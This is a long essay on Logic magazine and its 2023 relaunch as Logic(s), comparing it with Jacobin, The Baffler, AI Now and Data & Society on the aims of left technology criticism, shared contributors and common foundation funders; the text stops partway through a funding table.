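# Logic Magazine among left critics of technology: Jacobin, The Baffler, AI Now and Data &amp; Society

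## What Logic is and the four groups it is compared with

Logic is a small American print magazine about technology and power. Five people, at least three of whom worked in the tech industry, started it around the time of the 2016 presidential election and published eighteen issues between 2017 and 2022. In 2023 new leadership relaunched it as Logic(s). The staff, funding, design and much of the politics changed along with the title, so it helps to keep the two names distinct.

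Left-wing critics of technology in the United States also write for two older general magazines, Jacobin and The Baffler, and work at two research institutes, AI Now and Data & Society. A magazine that depends on subscriptions and an institute that writes reports for legislators have different readers, budgets and ideas of success, so any comparison between them is a bit rough.

### The magazine under its founders

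Ben Tarnoff, Moira Weigel, Jim Fingal and Christa Hartsock edited Logic, and Xiaowei Wang designed it. All four editors had been at Harvard, and *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions*, a March 2017 profile in Harvard Magazine, describes their backgrounds. Tarnoff had moved to San Francisco for an engineering job. Fingal had interned at The Believer, a literary magazine, and then worked at a company that made music-recommendation software. Hartsock was a fellow at the non-profit Code for America and brought in writers from feminist coding networks. Weigel, who is married to Tarnoff, was instead finishing a doctorate at Yale and had just published a book on the history of dating.

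Sources differ on whether Wang was a founder. The newsletter 5it (2017) named the four editors as cofounders and credited Wang with creative direction. But all five signed the editors' letter in the first issue, and Wang later used the title cofounder.

Logic's editors objected to technology journalism at least as much as to the industry. In *Disruption*, the manifesto of the first issue, they called most writing about technology "shallow and pointless". In their account, company publicists hand reporters a charming story about a founder, and the reporters take it because they are overworked, underpaid and due to file by the end of the day. Newsroom editors want pieces that people will share, which rewards caricature. Technology is then presented as either salvation or doom, and the people involved as a few stock figures like the boy genius and the fascist billionaire. Logic's editors were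 forgiving about this ("It's nobody's fault"), but they were also impatient with the scolds who denounced technology from their iPhones.

The editors wanted instead to ask how the tools work, who finances and builds them, who gets richer and who gets poorer, and which futures become possible and which don't. The magazine's name reflects these questions. Social scientists use "logic" to mean the rules by which a group of people operates, and engineers use it to mean the rules governing the path to a goal; the editors intended both meanings. They described themselves and their readers as "both insiders and outsiders", which they thought was the right position from which to describe a system.

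The manifesto is a good guide to what annoyed the founders, but it is weak evidence about the state of tech journalism in 2017. The editors named one outlet, TechCrunch, and cited no articles. Later statements by the magazine's people repeat the criticism but add little to it.

Sources disagree on whether Logic dates from 2016 or 2017. In the editors' letter, *hello world*, Fingal, Hartsock and colleagues recalled that they had decided to start a magazine "last year", and that "then Trump happened", so the decision dates from 2016 and the first issue from early 2017. Incite's *Logic(s) Magazine*, a project page at the Columbia University institute that later took the magazine in, gives 2016. The Stanford Daily's *Be shameless* (2021), a report of a talk by the editors, and CLMP's *Logic Magazine*, an entry in a directory of literary publishers, give 2017. The founders were already unhappy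 with tech coverage before Trump's victory, which convinced them that the problem was urgent. They promised a short book on resistance inside the industry, *Tech Against Trump*, and launched it in June 2017.

The editors started with little money, paying for the first issue out of their savings and printing 500 copies. Harvard Magazine reported that more than 60 percent of the issue's cost went to writers, and Fingal called paying people fairly "a pretty political statement" in a trade that often expects them to write for exposure. The editors had to turn away almost thirty people from the launch. They had incorporated as a non-profit and were about to try Kickstarter to fund the Trump book. Weigel said they chose print after studying how small magazines survive and concluding, against their expectations, that only a print product could keep one going. They hoped eventually to have at least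 one editor working full-time.

That hope doesn't seem to have been fulfilled. Four years and twelve issues later, none of the four editors worked on Logic full-time, according to The Stanford Daily. In *The Next Chapter*, the statement that announced the change of leadership, Abdurahman and Wang (2022) wrote that by the end of 2022 the core team was still mostly unpaid and burnout was a constant worry. They described subscriptions as the magazine's sole source of revenue, in contrast to the institutional and corporate grants that many non-profit publications raise, though "sole" may be slightly inaccurate given the books and the planned Kickstarter. Still, Logic always paid its contributors. It also kept to its schedule, publishing eighteen issues in six years, which matches the three a year that CLMP lists.

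### The relaunch and the exit from Columbia

The statement appeared in December 2022 in issue 18, titled "Pivot". From January, J. Khadijah Abdurahman would lead the magazine with Wang, who was staying on from the founding team. Abdurahman had edited the fifteenth issue, "Beacons", a year earlier, and the pair described it as the pilot for the new Logic. They thought the old Logic had largely achieved its aim of deepening the conversation about technology, but was getting harder to sustain, and that a magazine has to outgrow the moment that produced it.

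The magazine relaunched through Incite, a Columbia institute that does a lot of oral history and community research. Abdurahman had already founded a project there, We Be Imagining (Georgetown Law, *Khadijah Abdurahman*), which probably explains the choice. Incite committed to three years of administrative and other support, funded by three foundations, and said it aimed to make Logic(s) "a sustainable venture".

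The magazine's issues had held roughly eleven articles in black and white. By March 2024 they averaged twenty-five pieces in full colour, according to Incite's *Logic(s) grows its team with over twenty-five new copy editors* (2024). A bookseller's listing, The City Reader's *Logic(s)*, mentions the larger format and the many images. Poetry, fashion, comics and science fiction now ran beside the essays, and the editors billed Logic(s) as the first magazine to approach technology from Black, Asian and queer perspectives.

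Logic(s) also had money to pay writers and editors. Its *Pitch Us*, an undated notice from the first year or so of the relaunch, offered between $1,200 and $4,000 per piece, or about a dollar a word for prose. For 2025, Logic(s) offered part-time editorial fellows $8,000 each to commission and edit four pieces. This was a large change, since the founders had mostly edited for nothing, and subscriptions alone presumably could not have paid for it.

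Issues became less frequent, though. The promised schedule was still three a year in the notice to contributors, but two in the fellowship notice. Going by the numbering, four issues (19 to 22) appeared during the Columbia years. With two issues a year of twenty-five pieces each, readers got fifty pieces a year, up from about thirty-three under the old arrangement, for as long as the schedule held. Wang is not on Incite's list of the project team, which has Bones Jones as creative director. Incite gives no date or reason for Wang's absence.

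The arrangement with Columbia ended in 2025. On the sales page for *Issue 23* of Logic(s), "Land", the editors announced that the magazine had left Incite "by the skin of our teeth" and asked readers to donate, subscribe or become members. The issue came out around the start of November, since Garcia's *Lincoln and the Harvester C-100* (2025), a science-fiction story in it, is dated November 1.

Incite lists the magazine as a completed project, 2023 to 2025, which is consistent with a three-year commitment ending on schedule. The editors' phrase "by the skin of our teeth" suggests more difficulty than that, though it's hard to know how to read it. Both could be true, since a grant can end on time and still leave a magazine without funding. The appeal for donations is fairly strong evidence that three years at Columbia hadn't made Logic(s) self-supporting.

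The magazine's status in late 2026 is unclear. In June 2026 "Land" was still the newest issue in the online store, where Logic(s) continued to describe itself as appearing twice a year. In April, months after the magazine had left Columbia, its membership page still described donations as tax-deductible gifts to the university, "where Logic(s) is housed". The page offered tiers from $250 to $25,000 but seems not to have been checked closely, since it listed an $800 gift as part of the $500 membership. Logic(s) appears to have published neither a twenty-fourth issue nor a notice of closure since. It probably still exists, without an institutional home and short of money, but from outside it is hard to tell a long gap between issues from a quiet closure.

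### Jacobin, The Baffler, AI Now and Data & Society

At the Stanford talk in 2021, someone asked whether Logic had any competitors, and Tarnoff said, "We have no competitors." He had a point, because none of the four organisations closest to it does quite the same work.

Bhaskar Sunkara founded Jacobin, a socialist magazine, in 2010. A non-profit foundation publishes it as a print quarterly and a website with new articles every day. It is by far the largest of the three magazines. Its readers are socialists, trade unionists and people who might be persuaded to become either, and it covers technology alongside wages, elections and foreign policy. In 2017 Jacobin advertised itself as the "leading voice of the American left", a line that Harvard Magazine quoted to show how much less openly political Logic was.

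The Baffler is the oldest of the group. Thomas Frank and Keith White started it in 1988, with the motto "the journal that blunts the cutting edge", and it became known for mocking business culture. It came out irregularly for two decades, and less often after a fire destroyed its Chicago office in 2001. Frank revived it in 2010. It now comes out every two months from New York, with Matthew Shen Goodman as editor, and a non-profit foundation owns it. It mainly publishes long critical essays, along with fiction and poems, for a literary left-wing readership. The Baffler had taken up technology well before Logic existed. In 2014 it hosted a public debate about technology's future between Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, and David Graeber, an anarchist anthropologist and one of its contributing editors. The gap that Logic's founders saw in 2016 was perhaps real, but narrower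 than their manifesto suggested.

AI Now is a policy research institute in New York. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched it at New York University in 2017, after organising a symposium with the Obama White House in 2016, and it has since become independent of the university. It mainly publishes policy reports, intended for legislators, regulators, campaigners and the journalists who cover them. Its recent work is largely about the power a few very large companies have over AI.

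Data & Society is also an independent research institute in New York. The technology scholar danah boyd, who spells the name in lower case, announced it in 2013 and opened it in 2014. Janet Haven later became its executive director. Its staff and fellows, mostly social scientists, write research reports on how people live and work with data-driven systems, often using interviews and fieldwork. Other researchers, policymakers, journalists and advocacy groups read these reports. Compared with AI Now, it covers a wider subject and spends more of its effort on investigating what is happening than on drafting demands.

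### Techlash, AI ethics and critical AI studies

"Techlash" is the usual word for the turn of press, public and political opinion against large technology companies from about 2017. Sun's *take back the future!*, an essay from the technology newsletter Reboot, places the start slightly earlier, around the 2016 election. Either way, the techlash began at almost the same time as Logic's first issues. This makes it hard to credit the magazine with changing public debate, because harsher coverage after 2017 would be expected even if Logic had never existed.

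AI ethics is the professional and academic field that studies AI's harms, such as bias, and proposes principles, audits and rules for it. Someone in this field might test whether a face-recognition program makes more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, then recommend a fix or a standard the program must meet before anyone may use it.

Critical AI studies is academic work, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, that treats AI as a matter of labour, power and history. Given the same program, these scholars would be more likely to ask who labelled the photographs and for what pay, or why a police force wanted it. Plenty of people do both kinds of work, and the boundary is blurry and contested. The introduction to one of Abdurahman's interviews in Logic's "Beacons" issue attacked "the algorithmic bias discourse" for treating race mainly as a way to measure harm. On this view, racial regimes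 are "present from the very start" in how people design and deploy these systems, so a better audit at the end would come too late to address them.

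## What each group thinks criticism of technology is for

Most writers at these magazines and institutes think a handful of technology companies have too much power, but they disagree about what a critic can usefully do about it. Some want to give a political movement a programme, while others want to give a regulator or a judge something to act on. The editors of Logic(s) also want to change who gets to criticise technology.

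### The Baffler and the tame critics

Evgeny Morozov argued in *The Taming of Tech Criticism* that technology criticism can accomplish very little. The Baffler published the essay in March 2015, two years before Logic's first issue. It is partly a confession, because Morozov had long considered himself a technology critic.

Morozov's essay is also a review of Nicholas Carr's *The Glass Cage*, which argues that too much automation erodes people's skills and dulls their perceptions. Carr worried that self-driving cars would deprive drivers of skills that help make life fulfilling. Morozov replied that this worry makes sense only if the choice is between a normal car and a self-driving one. He argued that people in countries with excellent public transport don't seem miserable because automated trains underuse their brains. By comparing two kinds of car, Carr had skipped the political question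 of what transport should look like and who should pay for it. Morozov made a similar complaint about Carr's discussion of automated trading, which focuses on the fading skills of financial professionals rather than on what traders and their algorithms do to everyone else.

Morozov argued that most popular critics blame bad technology on bad thinking, meaning the foolish beliefs of founders and the laziness or infatuation of users. He thought it more plausible that people rely on apps because they are short of time, and that inventors build whatever attracts investment or subsidies. If so, better ideas won't fix much, because a critic can't talk a company out of its business model, and persuading shoppers to want nicer gadgets doesn't change the market. Morozov thought criticism has force only when critics attach it to a political project ("No vision, no critique"), and he saw no such project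 in America. In his view, critics like himself were at best "just making careers", and true radicals should put their effort into other struggles.

In *Evgeny Morozov has a litmus test for technology critics*, Carr agreed that popular debate had few radical views and would be better with more. But he objected to a test under which only critics with Morozov's politics count, and he defended studying how tools shape behaviour, perception and thought.

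Carr has a point. *The Glass Cage* has a chapter on how automated cockpits affect pilots' responses to emergencies, and a publicly owned airline would have that problem too. Morozov's case that Carr left things out is much stronger than his case that what Carr included is worthless. The essay is one contributor's view, although its attack on both the industry and its tamer critics suits the magazine's mocking style.

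### Jacobin and public ownership

Jacobin's writers have the kind of political project that Morozov found missing. Tarnoff (2016) set out one version in *The Internet Should Be a Public Good*, which Jacobin published that August, a few months before the first issue of Logic.

Tarnoff based his argument on the internet's history. The US military's research agency built the network that became the internet, because it could pay for work with no prospect of profit. It offered the network to AT&T, which turned it down. The National Science Foundation then extended the internet to universities, spending over $200 million on its own programme, and other public bodies probably added about $2 billion. Between 1991 and 1995 the foundation handed the core of the network over to private companies, and five of them ended up owning it. The government asked for no compensation and imposed no conditions.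 Tarnoff thought it could have charged the new owners fees, used the money to expand non-profit regional networks and guaranteed everyone cheap access. Nobody organised to demand this, partly because few people outside universities had heard of the internet.

On this view, criticism is useful because it teaches people that companies got the internet through a political decision. People can then imagine reversing that decision, and a movement can start to demand that. Tarnoff wanted public providers where feasible and regulated private ones elsewhere. His best example was Chattanooga, Tennessee, where the city-owned power utility began selling fast, affordable internet access in 2010.

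Later socialist writing extended the argument from cables to platforms. Jacobin's *A Socialist Silicon Valley* (2018) noted that American politicians were becoming more open to regulation, but argued that reformers would have to challenge private ownership. Tarnoff's 2022 book *Internet for the People* says that "the internet is broken because the internet is a business" (quoted in History News Network's *Ben Tarnoff on Building an Internet for the People*). Jacobin's *How to Make the Internet a Truly Public Good* (2022) also blames the profit motive for privacy violations, right-wing propaganda and the way algorithms entrench race.

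This is weaker than the argument about cables. Chattanooga is good evidence that a public utility can sell broadband, but not that public ownership would end surveillance or propaganda, and governments have their own reasons for collecting data. *A Marx for All Seasons* (Tarnoff and Nelson, 2023) quotes a more modest claim from the book, that people can't make democratic decisions about the internet while it belongs to firms that must put profit first to survive. That seems easier to defend, since it says public ownership is necessary for better choices without promising that they will follow.

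The socialist case also depends on labour. In the same interview Tarnoff pointed out that generative AI needs many poorly paid people to label data and check what the systems produce. He thought journalists and organisers should watch workers like the more than 150 in Nairobi who voted that May to form a union. Unlike most readers of criticism, such workers can bargain over a system because it depends on their work.

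Some Jacobin contributors doubt that the state can do the job. In *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, Tortorici and Scholz (2026) object that calls to "reclaim the state" rely on public agencies that have lost their funding and depend on private contractors. They also say that much of the left has retreated into "academic papers and panels" while the unions and co-ops that could act are dwindling. By that standard, an article about public ownership is of little use unless people are organising to bring public ownership about.

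### AI Now and research that officials can use

AI Now Institute (2018), introducing its third annual report, asked the narrower question of who is responsible when AI systems harm people and how to remedy the harm. Most of its ten recommendations were for those with the power to act. Agencies that already oversee fields such as health or criminal justice should audit AI there, as the aviation regulator does for aircraft, because a general AI agency would struggle to know enough about every field. Companies that sell software to governments should waive trade secrecy, because decisions are hard to contest when nobody may examine the software behind them. Consumer protection agencies should apply truth-in-advertising laws to AI products.

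The best argument for this kind of work is that it can help people soon. Someone whose benefits are wrongly cut off by a program needs a lawyer with evidence more than a theory of capitalism. AI Now pointed out that the people most at risk from AI are often the least able to contest its results, and it asked for more money for litigation, labour organising and community groups. Reporters can use the same findings, especially when they contradict what a company has told its customers.

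Data & Society's staff write fewer demands, so they may not share all of these aims. But a careful account of how a system affects the people who work with it is useful to regulators and reporters for much the same reasons.

### Logic and the view from below

Tarnoff made his objection to the experts in December 2021, in a postscript to Abdurahman's *A Body of Work That Cannot Be Ignored*, the editorial for Logic's "Beacons" issue. He first took back the founding manifesto's claim that most tech writing was shallow. The claim had become "less defensible", he wrote, because the techlash had brought very good reporting and better-informed criticism.

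But the techlash had also been "a mass credentialing event for a new class of experts" in fields such as AI ethics. Tarnoff recalled a conference at which a fairly prominent policy person proposed putting the "smartest people" from industry, government and academia in one room to work out the answers. The plan left out the people whose lives technology was reordering. He acknowledged that many of the experts do interesting work, and that "everyone needs to eat".

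Tarnoff named no institution, and AI Now fits the description only in part. It had asked for support for organisers in 2018, and by 2025 its leaders had moved closer to his view. Amba Kak, its co-executive director, said in remarks on the AI Now Institute website that the institute had been "quite focused" on government policy, but that such policy would fail unless people built power from below. The institute's 2018 recommendations began with stronger agencies, and organising came fifth and ninth. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) puts campaigns about ordinary people's material interests first, worker organising second and regulation third.

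That answers much but not all of Tarnoff's complaint. Kak wants enough popular pressure to make policy work. Tarnoff thinks the people at the bottom also know things the experts don't, and he took his argument for this from the feminist philosopher Nancy Hartsock.

Hartsock (1983), in *The Feminist Standpoint*, adapted to women an argument that Marxists had made about workers. Philosophers call it standpoint theory, and it goes roughly like this:

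1. The work people do and the conditions they live in shape what they notice and understand.
2. Where one group dominates another, the two live in opposed conditions and see society differently. The rulers' view is "both partial and perverse".
3. The dominated have to understand their rulers as well as themselves in order to get by, but the rulers can manage without understanding the dominated.
4. So the dominated are better placed to understand the whole arrangement, though they have to work this understanding out together, through political struggle.

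Tarnoff extended the conclusion to technology. He argued that the people whom technological systems "oppress, exploit, and exclude" perceive those systems most accurately, and that seeing technology from below gives people the knowledge to govern it.

The philosopher Alison Wylie, in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), illustrates how this could be true with a detective novel by Barbara Neely. Blanche, a black domestic worker, solves a murder in the rich white family that employs her. The family talk in front of her as if she weren't there, and she cleans up their messes and empties their rubbish. She checks what she learns with a network of other people in her position. She also has a lot of practice at reading employers, because her living depends on it. So she ends up with better evidence than the investigating authorities.

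Standpoint theorists don't claim that being oppressed makes somebody right. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* distinguishes a perspective, which anyone has because of their position, from a standpoint, which people achieve through collective struggle. A delivery driver's opinion of the app that assigns the deliveries therefore has no automatic authority. People who aren't drivers can also help to work out the drivers' standpoint, which leaves a role for Logic's founders, who had all been at Harvard.

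A more serious difficulty is that oppression often keeps people from the information they would need. Wylie, drawing on the philosopher Uma Narayan, gives the example of workers in Mexican export factories, who know well how managers squeeze work out of them but may not know why capital moved the factory there from West Virginia or might move it on to Indonesia. Technology probably makes this worse. People can't learn much about a statistical model by listening, as Blanche could with the family, and *Artificial Power* notes that people often can't see the automated systems used to judge them. A tenant rejected by a screening program may not know that the program exists.

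Who counts as "below" is also a problem. In *The Self Undermining of Feminist Standpoint Theory*, Lele (2025) points out that Hartsock originally based her argument on particular kinds of work, such as cleaning and raising children, which gave a reason why the people who do that work would see more clearly. In 1998, however, Hartsock wrote about the many standpoints of marginalised groups. These groups have no material position in common, so the original reason no longer applies. This is a problem for Tarnoff too, since "Beacons" covers sex workers, click workers, prisoners and disabled people.

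Lele goes too far in concluding that the later theory has little left to rest on except the guilt of the privileged. Wylie asks who is likely to know more about a particular question, and judges their claims by ordinary standards such as fit with the evidence and power to explain. Her version therefore doesn't need one group that sees best. Under it, a click worker is a good authority on how a labelling platform rejects work, but perhaps a poor one on who buys the labels.

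A weaker form of Tarnoff's claim survives this. People subject to a system know things about it that nobody else will learn without them, but to understand all of it they will usually also need engineers, economists and internal documents. The inference that this knowledge entitles them to govern the system is shakier, and he may not need it, because people have a right to a say in the systems that rule them even if they have no special insight into how those systems work.

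### Logic(s), open letters and policy

When Abdurahman and Wang took over the magazine, they promised to go further by "marrying our thought to the poor". They contrasted this with "centering the most harmed", a phrase they heard everywhere in liberal discussions of technology. A researcher who centres the harmed might interview a woman who has lost her Medicaid coverage and write up her case. Abdurahman and Wang also wanted to use her ideas about how the system works. They wanted more stories about software that decides who gets Medicaid or housing, and about the biometric systems of the UN's refugee agency, because they thought institutions try such tools on poor people before extending them to everyone else. They planned higher pay, writing workshops and close editing to help people without writing careers publish. This is a sensible response to Narayan's point, since it gives people some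 of what they need to produce theory.

Abdurahman was harsher about the experts than Tarnoff. In late 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI's harms (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*). That December Tarnoff read Abdurahman's essay "On the Moral Collapse of AI Ethics" and asked Abdurahman to contribute to Logic. Abdurahman proposed editing a whole issue instead, which became "Beacons", to move beyond "calling out the failure of the status quo" and offer an alternative.

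Its editorial contains Abdurahman's case against the open letter in which Google workers and outside supporters demanded Gebru's reinstatement and an apology. Abdurahman compared it to the Franck Report of June 1945, in which physicists from the atomic bomb project urged the US government not to use the bomb against Japan. The physicists understood the weapon better than anyone, but they waited until the last moment and then appealed to a government that would never listen. They could have taken what they knew to the public and built a movement. The letter to Google's executives likewise appealed to the conscience of a company whose core business depended on the models Gebru had criticised. Abdurahman wanted a mass movement of workers, tenants and technologists who would share ways to refuse such systems or limit their harm.

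The comparison is a little unfair to the people who signed. Former bomb scientists founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later in 1945, as the editorial mentions, so writing to the government didn't prevent scientists from addressing the public. Signing a letter is also a low-risk way for colleagues to find out who else might join something riskier. AI Now had treated employee protest as a force for accountability in 2018, and had urged technology companies to protect whistleblowers, organisers and conscientious objectors. Abdurahman could fairly reply that this recommendation is another appeal to the companies.

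The disagreement about reform is sharpest in issue 20 of Logic(s) (December 2023). In *Policy*, Abdurahman, Jones and Falco (2023) complain that people can now hardly think of policy apart from the state, so talk of policy becomes talk of reform, such as better training for police. Abolitionists want to get rid of police and prisons, and they distrust reforms that strengthen those institutions. On this view, a more accurate risk score might be worse than a less accurate one, because it would give an agency a better excuse to keep investigating poor families.

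Drawing on an interview with the scholar Safiya Noble, the editors instead offer a view of policy as a set of guidelines for planning Black life that are not tied to the state or to reform. They ask in the introduction what such guidelines would be, but don't really answer. Logic(s)'s *Policy* issue also has an analysis of a county's child-welfare software, based on data that the American Civil Liberties Union obtained, and a reforming official could use this sort of evidence.

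### Break-ups, public ownership and refusal

AI Now and Tarnoff disagree about what to do with big technology companies. *Artificial Power* welcomes the American antitrust cases against Google and Meta and supports breaking up big companies so that others can compete. In 2016 Tarnoff called faith in competition one of the "more damaging obsessions" of internet reformers. He argued that the internet needs a great deal of infrastructure and that splitting its owners into smaller businesses won't make them serve the public, so it would be better to accept their size and put them under democratic control. In 2022 he still thought the anti-monopoly push was not enough (Laczó 2022, *Why Waste Our Data in Online Malls?*). Another Jacobin article also doubts utility regulation, citing America's experience with investor-owned electricity companies.

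Tarnoff's argument is strongest for cables, where a second network down the same street is mostly waste. It's less clear that a country needs only one search engine or social network. But AI Now's own evidence helps him a little, since *Artificial Power* reports that AI start-ups can't grow without the largest companies' infrastructure. Making Google sell its browser, one of the remedies the Justice Department had requested, wouldn't change that.

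Refusal divides the institutes from the magazines less clearly. In 2018 AI Now wanted communities to have the right to reject facial recognition, and by 2025 it was calling for people to reject the industry's whole push towards large-scale AI. But it wants the state to enforce much of this through firm rules against the most harmful uses. If a city banned its police from using facial recognition, AI Now could count that as a success, while the abolitionists at Logic(s) would still want the police abolished.

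The case for refusing AI also depends on how useful AI is. *Artificial Power* stated that AI had no profitable uses, even on the horizon, and often failed at basic tasks. Those claims have held up poorly. The report also says that its argument about power holds whether or not the technology works, which is mostly right. But people give up more when they refuse something useful, so as AI improves, the case for taking it into public ownership becomes stronger relative to the case for refusing it.

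## Writers, articles and funders they have in common

Left critics of technology publish one another's work and take money from the same foundations, even though they disagree about whether to break up technology companies, own them publicly or refuse their products. AI Now and Data & Society have the closest ties, and the three foundations that paid for Logic(s) also support both institutes. Logic is linked to Jacobin mostly through Tarnoff. The Baffler has little documented connection with any of the others.

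### Weigel's report on Amazon

In January 2023, the month Logic's new leaders took over, Data & Society published a report on people who sell goods on Amazon by Moira Weigel, one of the magazine's founders.

Weigel had planned to study Amazon as she had studied other companies for Logic, by interviewing engineers anonymously. In *How Amazon Reshapes Small Business to Serve Itself*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, she explained why this failed. Amazon's full-time staff had signed non-disclosure agreements, and the few who talked each knew one component extremely well, such as the software that decides which products to show in which country, but couldn't describe the whole marketplace. A single mother in North Carolina who bought flip-flops at Target to resell on Amazon had to understand much more of it, because several times a week she had to work out what would sell for more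 on Amazon than at Target.

This is close to the argument for technology from below, although Weigel reached it by trial and error. She called the sellers' perspective "not quite from below", which seems right, since some had built businesses worth millions of dollars. She interviewed forty current and former sellers in the United States, Singapore, Hong Kong and China, and talked more informally with many others. According to Northeastern University's *Amazon is transforming what a small business is*, she worked on it for two years with help from a graduate assistant, Zhaozhou Dai.

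In *Amazon's Trickle-Down Monopoly*, Weigel (2023) argues that Amazon gained its power over retail mainly by recruiting small businesses and reshaping them, rather than by driving them out of business as people usually expect of a monopoly. Amazon wanted to sell everything without the risk of buying it all, so from about 2000 it let outside sellers list goods on its site. These sellers find and pay for the stock, and they bear the loss if it doesn't sell. Amazon later let them use its warehouses and delivery network for a fee. Those fees helped pay for redesigning the network and for Prime, its fast-delivery subscription.

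Sellers who arrive under these conditions design their businesses around Amazon. They choose products by studying its data, keep their stock in its warehouses and can borrow from it on terms tied to their performance scores. They also start to resemble Amazon, which is the "trickle-down" part. Some fill their homes and cars with goods, like miniature warehouses, and training courses that Amazon supports in China tell merchants to expect losses for the first six months. Sellers then find it very hard to leave, even when Amazon raises its charges or changes its rules. Weigel cites estimates that Amazon's share of an average sale rose from about 19 percent in the early 2010s to 34 percent and then to more than half. That share slightly overstates the squeeze because it includes advertising, storage and delivery, which any shopkeeper has to pay for.

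The most persuasive evidence is how sellers talked about the past. English speakers with little else in common called the years before 2010 the "Old Times", the next few years the "Wild West" and the period since the mid-2010s the "Jungle". They agreed on when each period began, and Weigel inferred that changes in Amazon's policies and algorithms had disrupted all their businesses at once. Sellers follow the same influencers, who may have spread the vocabulary, but they could notice on their own that a new rule had hurt sales.

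Amazon objected that the report didn't reflect the experience of all its sellers, most of whom use more than one sales channel. Weigel found that nearly everyone she interviewed had built their business for Amazon. Both could be true, because sellers told her they had tried their own websites, or Walmart's, and still made about 95 percent of their sales on Amazon. But interviews with forty people can't show what is typical of millions of sellers, so the report is better evidence of how sellers depend on Amazon than of how many do.

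Journalists covered the report within days, and each outlet emphasized a different part of it. Matsakis's *How Amazon turned small businesses into "day traders"* (2023), published by the news site Semafor, opened by comparing selling on Amazon to day trading and also discussed Amazon's Chinese merchants. Marketplace's radio interview, *Amazon is remaking small businesses in its own image, report says* (2023), was about what Amazon does to small firms. Vice's *Amazon Is Now a 'Para-State' Governing Global Commerce, Researcher Says* discussed Weigel's point that Amazon governs trade almost as a state would. Jacobin's *Amazon Increasingly Sets the Conditions of Global Commerce* presented the report as extending an existing metaphor of Amazon as an empire.

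Semafor and Marketplace identified Weigel as a professor at Northeastern University and named Data & Society as the report's publisher, as did Jacobin. Vice mentioned only Data & Society. The Semafor, Marketplace and Vice pieces did not mention Logic, but podcasts hosted by critics of technology did. Tech Won't Save Us called her a founding editor of the magazine, and Reimagining the Internet's *Taking Stock of the Everything Store with Moira Weigel* introduced her as a co-founder. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center announced the report as the work of its own faculty associate.

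So measuring Logic's reach by searching the news for its name would miss this case. Crediting the coverage to Logic would be equally wrong, because Weigel gave up the method she had used at the magazine, and Data & Society published her study and provided its editor, Patrick Davison. Davison asked her whether Amazon, in the sellers' "Wild West", was the land or the government sending people out to seize it. She went back to her transcripts and decided it was both, which became part of how she understood the sellers' position.

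### Who has written for whom

According to his biography on the website of Verso, a left-wing publisher, Tarnoff co-founded Logic and has written for Jacobin. The two magazines also covered some of the same subjects. Chattanooga's city-owned network was Tarnoff's best example in Jacobin in 2016. Logic later published an article about the network, whose ambitions the writer found "more collectivist" than Silicon Valley's. Another Logic contributor wrote about an old socialist problem, how to plan an economy democratically without endless meetings.

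Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, published an essay in *supa dupa skies (move slow and heal things)*, the May 2023 issue that was the magazine's first after it relaunched as Logic(s). Whittaker argues that Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century Englishman who designed mechanical calculating engines, built methods of controlling workers into those engines, and that these methods came from the management of plantations. The essay is critical AI studies rather than policy advice, and the editors presumably did not intend it for legislators, since they printed a Tamil translation beside it.

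The same issue has a science-fiction story by Edward Ongweso Jr., who writes on technology, finance and labour. By March 2024 he was the magazine's finance editor, according to the staff biographies in Logic(s) (2024). His biography mentions a podcast, This Machine Kills, but no work for The Baffler. Short biographies leave a lot out, though, and a full comparison of contributor lists would probably turn up some freelancers who have written for both magazines. Otherwise, the two are connected mostly by being similar kinds of magazine. In 2017 Harvard Magazine described Logic as hoping to join little magazines like n+1, The New Inquiry and The Baffler, a comparison that reflects its format and ambitions but isn't evidence of shared staff.

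Logic's articles also appeared outside this circle. In April 2019 ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, republished Shazeda Ahmed's "The Messy Truth About Social Credit". Ahmed opens by describing near-daily alerts about new articles on China's "social credit system" and says these articles rarely avoid several factual errors. ChinaFile's *Logic* (2019), a page listing what it took from the magazine, also includes an essay by Lü Pin on the deletion of Feminist Voices, a Chinese feminist outlet. The listing doesn't connect Ahmed with AI Now. It does show that editors who specialised in China thought Logic's work good enough to reprint, which is a better sign of quality than a friend's invitation to contribute.

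Tarnoff put an archive of Logic's first eighteen issues on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and AI models, but it doesn't allow a reliable count of contributors from the two institutes because the articles run together without bylines. The initials given for interviewees can also be ambiguous. One appears as "MW", which could stand for Meredith Whittaker or Moira Weigel. Whittaker seems more likely, because the interview is about what happens to people who complain about powerful colleagues at universities and tech companies. A reliable count would need the printed contents pages and a record of where each contributor worked at the time.

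The archive is more useful for seeing whom Logic's writers read. The introduction to an interview with André Brock, a scholar of Black digital culture, relies on Charlton McIlwain's history of the early Black internet. Data & Society's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists McIlwain as president of its board, but the magazine's link to him is through his scholarship and does not depend on that position.

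The evidence of ties between the two institutes is more direct. In AI Now's *Artificial Power* (2025), Brennan, Kak and Myers West thank a long list of outsiders for "contributions and feedback", including Data & Society's Brian Chen and its executive director, Janet Haven. The list also includes Sam Gordon of the TechEquity Collaborative, whose co-founder Catherine Bracy sits on Data & Society's board. "Contributions and feedback" could mean anything from rewriting a chapter to making a few comments. Still, AI Now would be unlikely to ask Data & Society's director for help with a flagship report if it considered the institute a rival or thought its approach misguided.

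The shared names show that these groups did not develop their views in isolation from each other, but they can't show that people agreed or that one learned from another. A byline shows only that a writer offered or agreed to write a piece and an editor wanted it. Logic(s) published Whittaker's essay seven months before its abolitionist issue on policy, but that is no evidence that AI Now wants to abolish the police. Tarnoff's complaint about credentialed experts appeared in Logic while Weigel, another of its founders, was researching a report for an institute with many such experts.

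### Who pays

Logic(s) overlaps with the institutes even more in its funders than in its writers. Incite lists three funders for the magazine: the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. All three have also supported both institutes.

| Funder | Logic(s) | AI Now | Data & Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation | $200,000 (2022) and $300,000 (2024) | Current funder in June 2024 | Grants covering every year from 2014 to 2025 |
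| MacArthur Foundation | $250,000 (2023) and $15,000 (2024) | $2 million (2026) | Grants covering every year from 2014 to 2026, including $500,000 announced in 2026 |
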